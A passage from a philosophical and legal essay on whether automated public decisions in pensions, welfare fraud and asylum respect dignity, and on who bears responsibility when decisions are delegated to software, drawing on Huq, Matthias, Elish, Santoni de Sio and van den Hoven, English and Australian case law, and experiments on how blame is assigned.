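Kant's idea supports the first premise, since an official who treats someone as an example of a class seems to regard her as interchangeable with its other members. Huq mentions a second possible basis, luck egalitarianism, which holds that society should remove the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Models often use traits that nobody chose, such as age, but so do many rules that few people object to, such as those that set the age at which a pension starts.

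One objection is that human officials generalise too. A caseworker who doubts a story because she has heard twenty like it is relying on a small sample. Huq adds that a machine can use individual evidence alongside statistics. He also points out that governments already use population figures to justify universal rules, such as compulsory seat belts and school vaccinations, and he sees no reason why similar evidence should be unfit for predictions about bail or parole.

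Huq himself sets out most of a reply for decisions about what someone has already done. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen had been red, the owner would still have believed it was blue but the friend would not, so the friend's evidence is sensitive to the truth.

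Suppose 95 of every 100 housing claims with a certain profile are false, and an agency refuses a claimant because she fits that profile. She would fit it just as well if she were honest, whereas her payslips would probably look different if she were lying about her income.

Huq thinks this difference matters mainly for deterrence. If the agency refuses everyone with the profile, those people gain nothing by being honest, but in his view the interest in deterrence belongs to the state rather than to the person. Yet the claimant seems to have an interest of her own, because if she will lose her rent money whether or not she cheats, she cannot protect herself by obeying the law.

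Still, the reply supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's. Software that reads payslips has sensitive evidence, while an official who refuses everyone with a score above 70 does not. The complaint is about the kind of evidence used, so a perfect machine with the right evidence would satisfy it. The objection that a model trained on past cases is still generalising, however much it reads about the claimant, seems to apply equally to an experienced official.

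A pension increase involves no inference about the pensioner, so nobody has misjudged her. A fraud flag is most objectionable when it leads straight to a refusal, and much less so when it leads to a request for payslips. Asylum is more complicated because the claimant often wants the official to see him as a member of a class. His case may depend on general evidence that the police torture members of his party. But he can fairly object if an official or a program concludes that he is lying on the grounds that other people from his country have lied.

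### Reasons from someone who can answer

Officials who use power over someone usually have to tell her why. Huq quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who sees giving reasons as a form of respect and a way of "opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". If that is right, a printed explanation may not be enough:

1. Respect requires whoever exercises power over a person to justify it to her, listen to her answer, and be willing to change course because of it.
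2. Software can produce a justification, but it does not hold the reasons it prints and cannot answer for them.
3. So a decision by software alone fails to respect her, however good the printed reasons are.

Having a human sign the decision doesn't obviously help. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in contested claims for unemployment benefit. The tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence and draft a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling, and the state agency would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes a referee can perhaps check that the reasons look sensible, but she can hardly have arrived at them herself, so a claimant who wrote back to dispute them would be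 addressing someone who hadn't done the reasoning.

Huq doubts that the state has a general duty to give people reasons. The US Supreme Court turns away appeals without explanation, trial judges rule on evidence without stating grounds, and legislators change people's lives by statute without justifying every clause. He argues that government could not function if every use of state power needed full reasons. He also thinks that machine decisions rest on human reasons, which people gave earlier, when they chose the training data and decided what the model should predict. Reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's.

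The point about design seems only half right, because the designers had reasons for a policy towards claims in general but knew nothing about this claimant. She cannot tell them that the second job belongs to somebody else. She can tell an appeal officer, so the argument seems to require that she can reach an accountable person, but not necessarily that a person makes the initial decision.

If the machine were perfect, the conversation would have nothing to correct, so anyone who still wanted it would have to value being heard apart from its effect on the result. Huq looks for such a value in American criminal procedure and thinks that the right to counsel mainly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for her, rather than a right to take part in person. He suspects that the wish for a human listener is "little more than an aesthetic preference", one that today's children may not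 share. He may be right, but people also want an apology from whoever hurt them, even when it doesn't change their compensation, and few would call that an aesthetic preference.

This argument has little to say about the pension. Its reason is a published price index, and the pensioner needs someone to answer her only if her record is wrong. A fraud flag is different because it leads to an accusation, which invites an answer in a way that a calculation does not. In the asylum case the man's account is most of the evidence. If software refuses him, nobody has listened to that account and decided not to believe it, and he may reasonably feel that the state has not yet dealt with his claim at all. (How often people do feel this way is a matter for surveys.)

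### Judges who could themselves be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, start from the position of the judge instead of the needs of the person judged. They call their ideal role-reversibility:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, under the same law and the same process.
2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
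3. So a machine's judgment violates a democratic ideal, even if it is more accurate than any human's.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be a defendant herself, and knowing this gives her task a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They think it also makes the verdict an act of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another instead of submitting to an outside power. They suggest, half in jest, that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. A favourable review in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, contrasts their article with a tendency among legal scholars to treat automation and standardisation as an ideal.

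Unlike the argument from individual judgment, this one is meant to apply even to a machine that decides perfectly. In a later article, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say it would hold even if machines became demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that a society with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. A human judge who was immune from the law she applied might be careless about harsh sentences or favour people like herself, and making her liable to the same law restrains her. A machine does not benefit from being exempt and has no friends to protect, so there may be nothing for role reversal to restrain. On this view, role reversal could be necessary for democratic judgment by humans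 but not by machines.

Much turns on whether shared vulnerability is valuable only for its effects. If it is, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply looks strong. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that self-rule is partly *made up* of citizens judging citizens, in the way that an election is made up of people voting. A program that predicted everyone's vote perfectly would produce the same parliament, and many people would still think that no election had taken place. That is a real reply, though it works best for institutions that are supposed to express self-rule, like a jury, and less well for a benefits office. (Ebrahimi Afrouzi is no simple champion of AI judges, having since published a separate argument against them in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).)

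Tamez and Symons, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, distinguish the dignity that judges have as human beings, which they cannot lose, from the dignity of judicial office, which can diminish. If courts let software write their judgments, that may diminish the dignity of the office. This would be a loss to the legal system, but not necessarily a violation of the defendant's dignity.

The role-reversal argument fits the three cases unevenly. It does not apply when a pension rises, because nobody is being judged. A caseworker who reviews fraud flags could lose her job and apply for housing support herself, so she roughly meets the condition. But an official who decides asylum claims is normally a citizen, and her own country will not deport her. She could become a refugee somewhere else, but that is a weak form of role reversal. Taken strictly, the argument would count against most human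 asylum officials as well as against software, even though asylum is the case where people most want a human to decide.

### Mercy and the hope that people change

The most prominent recent statement of a religious argument is a papal encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, dated 15 May 2026. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, warns in paragraph 102 that institutions may fully delegate decisions about employment, credit, public services and reputation to automated systems. In a phrase he quotes, such systems do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness, and above all, the hope that people are able to change". One can lay the argument out like this:

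1. A humane institution keeps open the possibility of treating someone better than the rules or her record require.
2. Only someone who understands from within what it is to fail and to forgive can do this as an act of mercy.
3. AI systems have no such understanding.
4. So an institution that delegates its decisions to them entirely has closed off mercy.

Leo supports the third premise in paragraph 99, where he says that these systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and lack a moral conscience, though they can simulate empathy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reach a similar view from legal philosophy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They think that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

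Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because an official may grant it but nobody can demand it. He adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, and that it would be odd to begin reviving it with algorithms. His first point is weaker than it seems, because a person might have a claim to a decision-maker who could show mercy without having a claim to mercy. A prisoner, for example, has no right to a pardon, but he could still complain if the government abolished the office that reads pardon petitions.

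Huq allows, however, that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has produced a decision. Mercy may therefore call for someone with the power to forgive a debt or lift a penalty afterwards, but it doesn't require a human to make the original decision.

People who want decisions to allow for the possibility of change are partly asking for accuracy. Huq cites public concern that risk scores for child abuse fail to reflect a parent's effort to turn her life around. A better model would take account of that effort, and a perfect one would weigh it correctly. But even a perfect model would not give someone a chance that the evidence does not support. A magistrate who says "one more chance" to a man who will probably reoffend is choosing to act on something besides the forecast, rather than making a forecasting error, and he may harm someone else as a result.

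Judges who have the power to be lenient can use it unequally. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm, were no longer binding. One study he cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive six extra months. Another found that racial disparities grew even after controlling for the offender and the crime. Huq concludes that the added human judgment may well have done more harm than good.

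Leo's case rests on responsibility as well as mercy. In paragraph 103 he objects to letting an algorithm choose who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". He concedes that empathy can be simulated, but says that political responsibility also disappears, and that exclusion looks neutral and so becomes hard to contest. He wants people to understand mercy as "real political actions" and not as a show of feeling. In paragraph 104 he says that a system which excludes people without any possibility of appeal already contradicts their dignity, however well someone uses it. In paragraph 105 he calls for clear responsibility at every stage, from designers to users, with identifiable people who have to justify decisions and repair the harm they cause.

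These later paragraphs seem to be the stronger part of the case, because a reader who doubts Leo's account of consciousness, or expects machines to acquire feelings one day, can still accept that someone should answer for an exclusion. The passage warns against *full* delegation and calls for legal frameworks, independent oversight and, at times, slower adoption, but it does not go as far as requiring a human for every decision.

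There is nothing to forgive in a pension increase, though there may be when the office has overpaid someone for two years and wants the money back. In the fraud case, mercy becomes relevant once the facts are clear. Suppose the claimant did fail to declare three weeks of work, in a month when her mother was dying. A rule can set the penalty, but only someone with discretion can waive it. For asylum, mercy may be the wrong idea, because refugees are legally entitled to protection and treating it as a kindness would be a step backwards. Mercy becomes relevant later, when a man does not qualify as a refugee and the state must decide whether to let him stay anyway because he is ill or has children at school. Leo himself speaks of migrants in terms of rights and justice, and in paragraph 81 he calls their treatment a litmus test of social justice.

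### Options framed before any choice

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026), a preprint, is about what happens before the moment of decision, whereas the preceding arguments are about the moment itself. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big choices that change the person making them and are hard to undo. To opt is to face such a choice as one's own. She contrasted opting with converting, in which a person is pushed into new values, and with drifting, in which a person slides into a future through inertia or procedure.

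Ji worries that AI can preserve the outward signs of opting while moving people towards drift. A system ranks the possible paths or classifies a family's need, and the person then applies, accepts or fails to appeal. It looks as if she has chosen. Yet by then a need has become a predicted cost, a risk has become a probability and an opportunity has become an eligibility threshold. Applied to official decisions, the argument might go:

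1. Respect for a person's agency includes leaving her some part in settling what a major decision about her life is about.
2. Systems that classify her beforehand fix which facts count and which futures look realistic, on terms she cannot examine.
3. So they can take away her agency even if she may consent, choose between options or appeal.

A sceptic will say that institutions have always done this. Paper forms have boxes, statutes define who counts as a household, and claimants can change neither. Human caseworkers also steer people, often without noticing. Ji would presumably reply that an AI system's terms are more opaque and apply on a much larger scale, and that disadvantaged people are least able to bear the harm when the system misdirects them. That is plausible, but it makes the problem one of degree. A published scoring rule that parliament had debated might leave people more agency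 than an experienced official who decides by habit.

A perfect machine would not answer this complaint, because it would still measure whatever someone had told it to measure, and a perfect human official using the same categories would not answer it either. The argument is therefore a poor one for human review, but a better one for giving claimants a say when an agency designs its categories. Ji criticises oversight debates that focus on the professional using the system and overlook the person whose case is being decided. Huq reaches a related conclusion for a different reason. He accepts that machine learning may increase the power of states and companies over individuals, but thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered people to correct that imbalance by each invoking a right to a human decision.

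The pension again raises little difficulty, since the law sets its terms openly. In the fraud case, the claimant can dispute whether she had a second job, but not the agency's earlier decision to treat changes of address as a sign of dishonesty. The asylum seeker may lose the most. If an interview tool requires dates and places in order, and he remembers his detention only in fragments, he has to tell his story in a form that makes it look false before anyone considers whether it is true.

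### Officials who humiliate and reviewers who err

These arguments assume that a human decision-maker shows a respect that a machine cannot, and Huq thinks advocates of human decisions have not justified that assumption. In busy welfare offices and criminal courts, an official may judge people in minutes. The person has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, possibly in front of others, and the stranger may dislike her for a bad reason or for none. A machine that does not judge her character could do less damage to her sense of her own standing.

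The British sham-marriage tool partly supports this, since officials, not the software, asked red-rated couples about their sex lives. Some couples might well have preferred a machine that checked their records and left them alone. Others might say that the rating and the officials' questions both contributed to their humiliation, because the rating singled them out for it.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the habit of defending automation by pointing to human failings. They argue that this defence oversimplifies both human and automated decisions, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. The comparison also overlooks that an official who sneers at a claimant wrongs her, and that she can say so, because he could have behaved decently. Software can neither sneer nor behave decently, and whether a claimant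 is better off with it depends a good deal on how her local officials behave.

Huq's other objection is that human review can add errors as well as remove them. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. He also expects appeals to benefit the wrong people. Honest claimants like Catherine Taylor will appeal, but so will dishonest ones, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them apart. People with money or education are also more likely to appeal, whether or not their claims are true.

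How much this matters depends on how accurate the software is. The fraud model from earlier flagged 65 claims, of which 49 were honest. If a reviewer checks them all and clears 80% of the honest claims but also, by mistake, 10% of the dishonest ones, she clears about 39 honest claims and about two false ones. If she reviews 65 flags from a better model, about 62 of them correct, at the same rates, she clears about two of the three honest claims and about six false ones. Her review then adds more errors than it corrects, though someone who thinks refusing an honest family is much worse than paying a false claim might still want her to do it.

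So Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforced through audits and better design. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled by the same pattern in legislation. She sees significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport, yet lawmakers are more eager to require a human when the stakes are higher. This may be partly because they care about something besides accuracy. If so, they should be willing to admit that protecting it means accepting six false claims.

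Huq limited his case to decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to support predictions, and he excluded many matters that courts settle at trial. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a later discussion of his article in The Regulatory Review, notes that AI has changed dramatically since 2020. Tools like the one in Nevada now draft reasons for contested cases, which Huq's comparison of human and machine *predictions* doesn't really cover. Good statistics exist on who reoffends, but nothing comparable exists for whether a torture survivor is telling the truth, because outside evidence is so rarely available.

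### Whether dignity is too vague to decide cases

Huq would rather not use the word "dignity" until someone defines it. He cites a 2011 survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions, ranging from the status of an institution to personal liberty. He also quotes Schopenhauer, who called it the "shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". More careful theories exist, such as Martha Nussbaum's, which ties dignity to what people are able to do and be, and Jeremy Waldron's, which ties it to the rejection of certain social ranks. Huq thinks neither obviously applies to algorithms.

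The charge that dignity is too vague to settle such cases has some force. Two judges might both sincerely want to protect an asylum seeker's dignity. One forbids software to refuse his claim, because nobody would have heard his story. The other worries more about a hostile official making him describe his torture for a third time, and would let software grant the claim from the documents if it can. Neither judge is misusing the word, so appealing to dignity gives little help in choosing between their rulings.

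The concept of dignity may still have content, since many legal terms, such as "reasonable", have both clear and disputed cases. Torture violates dignity under any definition, while the yearly pension increase does not. The five arguments are also attempts to supply the definition that Huq asks for, and readers can assess each one without using the word "dignity". For example, it takes no theory of human worth to understand why an honest claimant might object to the evidence when an agency refuses her because of her profile, or why a man might object that nobody heard his account.

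It is less clear what the appeal to dignity adds. In German law, at least, calling a wrong a violation of dignity means that nothing can outweigh it, and the five arguments support that claim much less well than they support the claim that a wrong exists. A state might owe an asylum seeker a human listener and still be justified in using software to grant clear claims in a week when 40,000 people are waiting in camps. Role reversal and the wish for a human listener give reasons that would hold even if the machine were perfect, but it is hard to show that they outweigh every opposing reason. Judges who invoke an inviolable right have to show this, so they have good cause to invoke it sparingly. Legislators can reserve a decision for humans because they think it wiser, without claiming that every alternative violates dignity.

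## Who is responsible when a decision is delegated

Leo XIV objects to algorithmic exclusion partly because nobody bears responsibility for it. Whether he is right depends on what kind of responsibility he means. Suppose a model flags an honest housing claimant for fraud, a caseworker approves the refusal, and the claimant loses her flat. She may want to blame someone who did wrong and deserves her resentment. She may want money from whoever is legally liable. Or she may want someone to explain what happened and try to justify it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, uses "accountability" to mean this duty to explain and justify.

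Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain a decision often fall on different people. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and a minister may have to explain to parliament a mistake she didn't know about when it was made. An official who suspected that the refusal was wrong and kept quiet deserves some blame, though he will probably never owe the claimant compensation. So even if nobody is to blame, the claimant may still have a right to compensation or an explanation.

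### Knowledge and control

Blame is the hardest of the three to assign. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts about it and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. But ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better. A caseworker who never opens the payslips on her desk, for example, should have known from them that the claimant was honest.

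Delegation makes both conditions harder to meet, even when the delegate is human. A minister who leaves 10,000 decisions to her officials knows the facts of very few of them. But the officials can answer for their own decisions, so there is still someone to blame. If software makes the decisions instead, it can't deserve resentment on most philosophical accounts.

Software also tends to divide knowledge and control among different people. The developer knows how often the model is wrong but has never heard of the claimant. The caseworker has the claimant's file but can't see what produced the score. Her manager decides how long she may spend on the file and may know nothing about the model or the claimant.

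### The responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who then uses it takes on responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is.

Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour can change after they leave the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to office tower traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had altered its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, which he calls a responsibility gap. He argues that society must either accept such gaps or give up the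 machines, and he doesn't think giving them up is realistic.

But an agency can be answerable for a model's errors without being able to predict each one. In the earlier fraud example, a threshold of 70 flagged 65 claims, of which 49 were honest. Nobody could have predicted which honest claimants would be flagged, but anyone who had tested the model knew roughly how many would be. The people who chose the threshold anyway had both knowledge and control, as did those who decided whether a flag would lead to a request for payslips or straight to a refusal.

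Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual does not properly disclose the dangers, though he calls this "a different point". He also says that when a machine's limits are known beforehand, society as a whole has decided to accept the risk for the sake of the benefits. In decisions about people, these earlier choices seem to matter most. An agency that is unsure how a model will behave can test it on old claims first, or not buy it.

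Matthias's argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that deployed decision systems run on models that their developers trained beforehand. Such a model will treat the same claim the same way next month unless someone updates it. It may still be too complex for anyone to see why it gave a claim a score of 74, which also worried Matthias. But this opacity is a known property of the product, and the buyer chose to accept it.

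Some gaps in responsibility probably remain. Suppose an agency tests its model thoroughly, publishes the error rate and has caseworkers check every flag, but still refuses an honest woman her rent money because two official databases contain the same false record. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so the public pays for the loss. The same approach seems right for the agency. The public benefits from quicker decisions, so it should pay for the unavoidable mistakes, and the woman should get her money and an explanation.

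Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and dismisses the idea of closing the gap by having a human check each result, because a clinic with an expert available for every diagnosis would not need the machine. Welfare offices do have caseworkers, but the agency usually buys the software so that they can spend less time on each file. If it then holds them responsible for every error, they must answer for checks they no longer have time to make.

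### The moral crumple zone

Such a reviewer is in what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and often the people who built or run it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given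 them misleading information, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Matthias expects that nobody can justly be blamed, but Elish describes how someone is blamed anyway. This may happen because people who want a culprit and can't easily find one settle for whoever was closest to the decision. The clerk who approves 300 refusals a day is easy to blame because her name is on the letters.

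The law can encourage companies to add a nominal human reviewer. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role, so it would have given companies another reason to do this. They also quote Green's complaint that oversight policies allow agencies to "shirk accountability" for harm done by flawed algorithms.

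A reviewer may not know whether she has any control. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had improved the interface. They had some reason for doubt, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

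Elish chose accidents that drew heavy press coverage, so her examples don't show how often reviewers in benefit or visa offices take the blame. Most wrong refusals never reach a newspaper, and perhaps more often nobody gets blamed. The blame is also sometimes deserved, since a caseworker who has the payslips, the time to read them and the authority to approve a claim may still refuse it without looking.

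### Tracking and tracing

If a nominal reviewer isn't enough to keep people responsible, something else is needed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), written for the debate about autonomous weapons, draws on philosophical work on free will to set two conditions for such control.

The first condition is tracking. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes the requirement that a system should be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". In practice, when a morally relevant fact changes, the result should change too. If the second job on the claimant's tax record turns out to belong to someone else with the same name, that is a reason to pay her. A process that refuses her whether or not the job is hers fails the condition, no matter how many people approve the refusal.

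The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. A data scientist who knows the model well but thinks its use is no concern of hers would not satisfy the condition, nor would a clerk who accepts responsibility for a model she has no means of understanding.

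*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that such control depends more on how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons than on how directly they operate it. The yearly pension increase could therefore be under meaningful human control even though nobody reads the individual adjustments. Legislators chose the formula for a reason, the software follows it, and identifiable people understand and answer for it. The 300 refusals a day could fail both conditions even with a human in the loop.

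Someone still has to decide whose reasons count. A minister who wants fewer successful claims and a claimant who wants a fair hearing both have reasons, and a fraud model can respond well to the minister's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. This rules out a model built just to save money, but people can still disagree about what a fair asylum system should respond to. Tracing also has a weakness, because one well-informed person may satisfy it even if she has no power to stop the system. If an agency appoints an "AI responsible officer" without that power, she becomes a crumple zone, blamed for failures she could not prevent, however well she understands the system.

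### Delegation in public law

Courts reviewing a government decision usually begin by asking whom Parliament authorised to make it. In English law that person must normally make the decision personally, but ministers are a large exception. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, because no minister could attend personally to every decision and the minister must still answer to Parliament for each one.

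It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to software, which is not an official and nobody can discipline or promote. Legislators have often avoided the question by expressly authorising computers to make decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make some decisions and treats them as the minister's own.

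An official who only consults a score has not delegated the decision, so she needs no authority to delegate. But she can still act unlawfully if she follows the score as a fixed rule or lets whoever designed it dictate the outcome. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that a core principle of public law is that a decision about an individual must rest on that person's circumstances. A rubber-stamped decision can therefore be challenged under public law whether or not it counts as "solely" automated under data protection law.

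Another question is whether there is a decision if nobody has thought about the case. In December 2014, an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter saying that he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars. A computer had generated the letter after a tax officer entered some details into a template. Pintarich paid the lump sum, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

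In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The tax office's letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because he thought the law would have to take account of automated systems increasingly producing decisions without any human mental process.

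The majority's view may look like a victory for human judgment, but it allowed an agency to disown its own letter at a citizen's expense. Its effect on refusals could go either way. If nobody has reached a conclusion about an asylum claim, an automated refusal may not be a decision, and the applicant could insist that his claim is still open. But people can usually appeal only against a decision, so he might instead find that he has nothing to appeal against. A statute that treats the computer's output as the minister's decision avoids both problems. (The ruling concerned a template letter and not AI, and it does not bind courts outside Australia.)

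When a statute makes a public authority responsible for an automated refusal, or an official signs the refusal, the authority can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. The power to decide belongs to the authority, not its supplier, and software is not a legal person that can be sued. A court can therefore quash an unlawful refusal and order a fresh decision without finding anyone at fault. Compensation is harder to get, because in England a person must show more than an unlawful decision, such as negligence or a breach of human rights. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published non-binding guidance in July 2026 on how the law of England and Wales applies to AI harms that nobody intended.

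The authority remains liable to the person but should not necessarily bear the whole cost. Louise Hooper, a barrister who gave evidence alongside Lefley, said that the state is the duty bearer for human rights and would be responsible if private companies breached them. She also objected, as the committee later did, to developers passing liability on to deployers. These positions are compatible if the agency compensates the claimant first and then recovers money from the supplier, though that works only if the contract allows it and the supplier can pay. Hooper reported that American insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI liabilities from their cover. If regulators agree, the taxpayer could end up paying.

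All of this depends on the claimant knowing there is something to challenge and being able to afford to challenge it. Lefley told the committee that many people cannot pursue judicial review because of the time and cost.

### Whom people blame in experiments

What people feel about blame can't settle who deserves it, but it affects how carefully reviewers work and whom the public wants punished.

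Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time participants had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, but a support system let some participants choose any of them and limited others to four, two or one. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

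Participants with a single option felt significantly less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had caused less and known less. People with two options and people with six did not differ significantly, so a small amount of choice seems to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. No available choice could have prevented the final crash, which suggests that the feeling of responsibility depends on apparent control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer pseudo-choices to make overseers feel responsible.

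The study is less clear about whether people shifted blame to the AI. Its abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but its results section reports a significant difference between participants who had one option and those who had six.

People may hold a human more responsible for a mistake when that person works with an AI rather than another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way, with no indication of which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they assigned between 7 and 14 points more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The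 largest difference was 65.6 against 51.4. The pattern held when participants imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI as having less autonomy. They did not preregister the studies, and describing the AI as a teammate may have influenced the answers.

A different comparison appears to show the opposite. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 young adults one of three versions of a legal decision that had turned out badly. When the AI only searched and organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. This fell to 4.44 when the AI drafted a recommendation that the human could revise, and to 3.87 when the human mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 in the first version to 4.76 in the third. Several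 things changed between versions at the same time, so the results don't show which changes affected the ratings.

The results don't really conflict, because Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI one, whereas Liu and Li gave an AI more of the work. Together, they suggest that people will excuse a reviewer with little power if someone tells them how little she had. A refusal letter that says only "an official considered your claim" doesn't tell the claimant how much power the official had.

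Studies of advice have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. On a scale where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser, human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. Participants punished the decision-maker about equally in both cases. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) found that people felt less responsible for a wrong choice if a machine had suggested it than if a human expert had. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people divide money jointly with a human or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt.

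People may still be tempted to hand over unpleasant decisions. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech found that people facing a real moral decision delegated it more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person.

These experiments mostly measure how much responsibility people assign to the machine and to the human closest to the decision. Faas and colleagues also asked about the developer but acknowledge that they left out the deployer, such as a ministry that bought the system. The research therefore provides little evidence about whether people would blame the deployer, which is often the better candidate.

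### One wrongful asylum refusal

The man mentioned earlier, who says that the police in his country tortured him, was interviewed through an interpreter. The details here are invented. He first said that the police arrested him in March and later said May, but explained that they had arrested him twice. The ministry's software condensed the long transcript to two pages, which included both dates but left out the explanation. A caseworker refused the claim because the man appeared to have contradicted himself.

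The developer had found that 6 per cent of summaries in its tests left out something important, but hardly any of the test interviews had involved an interpreter. The ministry holds 10,000 interviews a year, so it could expect at least 600 summaries with important omissions. If one in ten of them changes the result, the ministry wrongly refuses 60 people a year.

The caseworker did not know that the explanation existed. Her target was ten decisions in a 37.5-hour week, which left three hours and 45 minutes for each. Writing a refusal took about three hours, and reading a full transcript took two. She could not have read every transcript, so it would be unfair to blame her simply for not reading this one in full. But the two dates decided this case, and she could have searched the transcript for "May" in five minutes. That makes her somewhat to blame, unless her manager had forbidden even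 a search. She owes the man an honest record of what she read, and she must report the mistake once she learns of it.

Her manager knew the target and could do the same arithmetic. He could have lowered the target, or told his superiors that nobody was checking the summaries. If he did neither, he deserves more blame than she does, because he made careful review impossible in every case. He has a duty to give his staff enough time to do the job and to tell his superiors truthfully how they do it.

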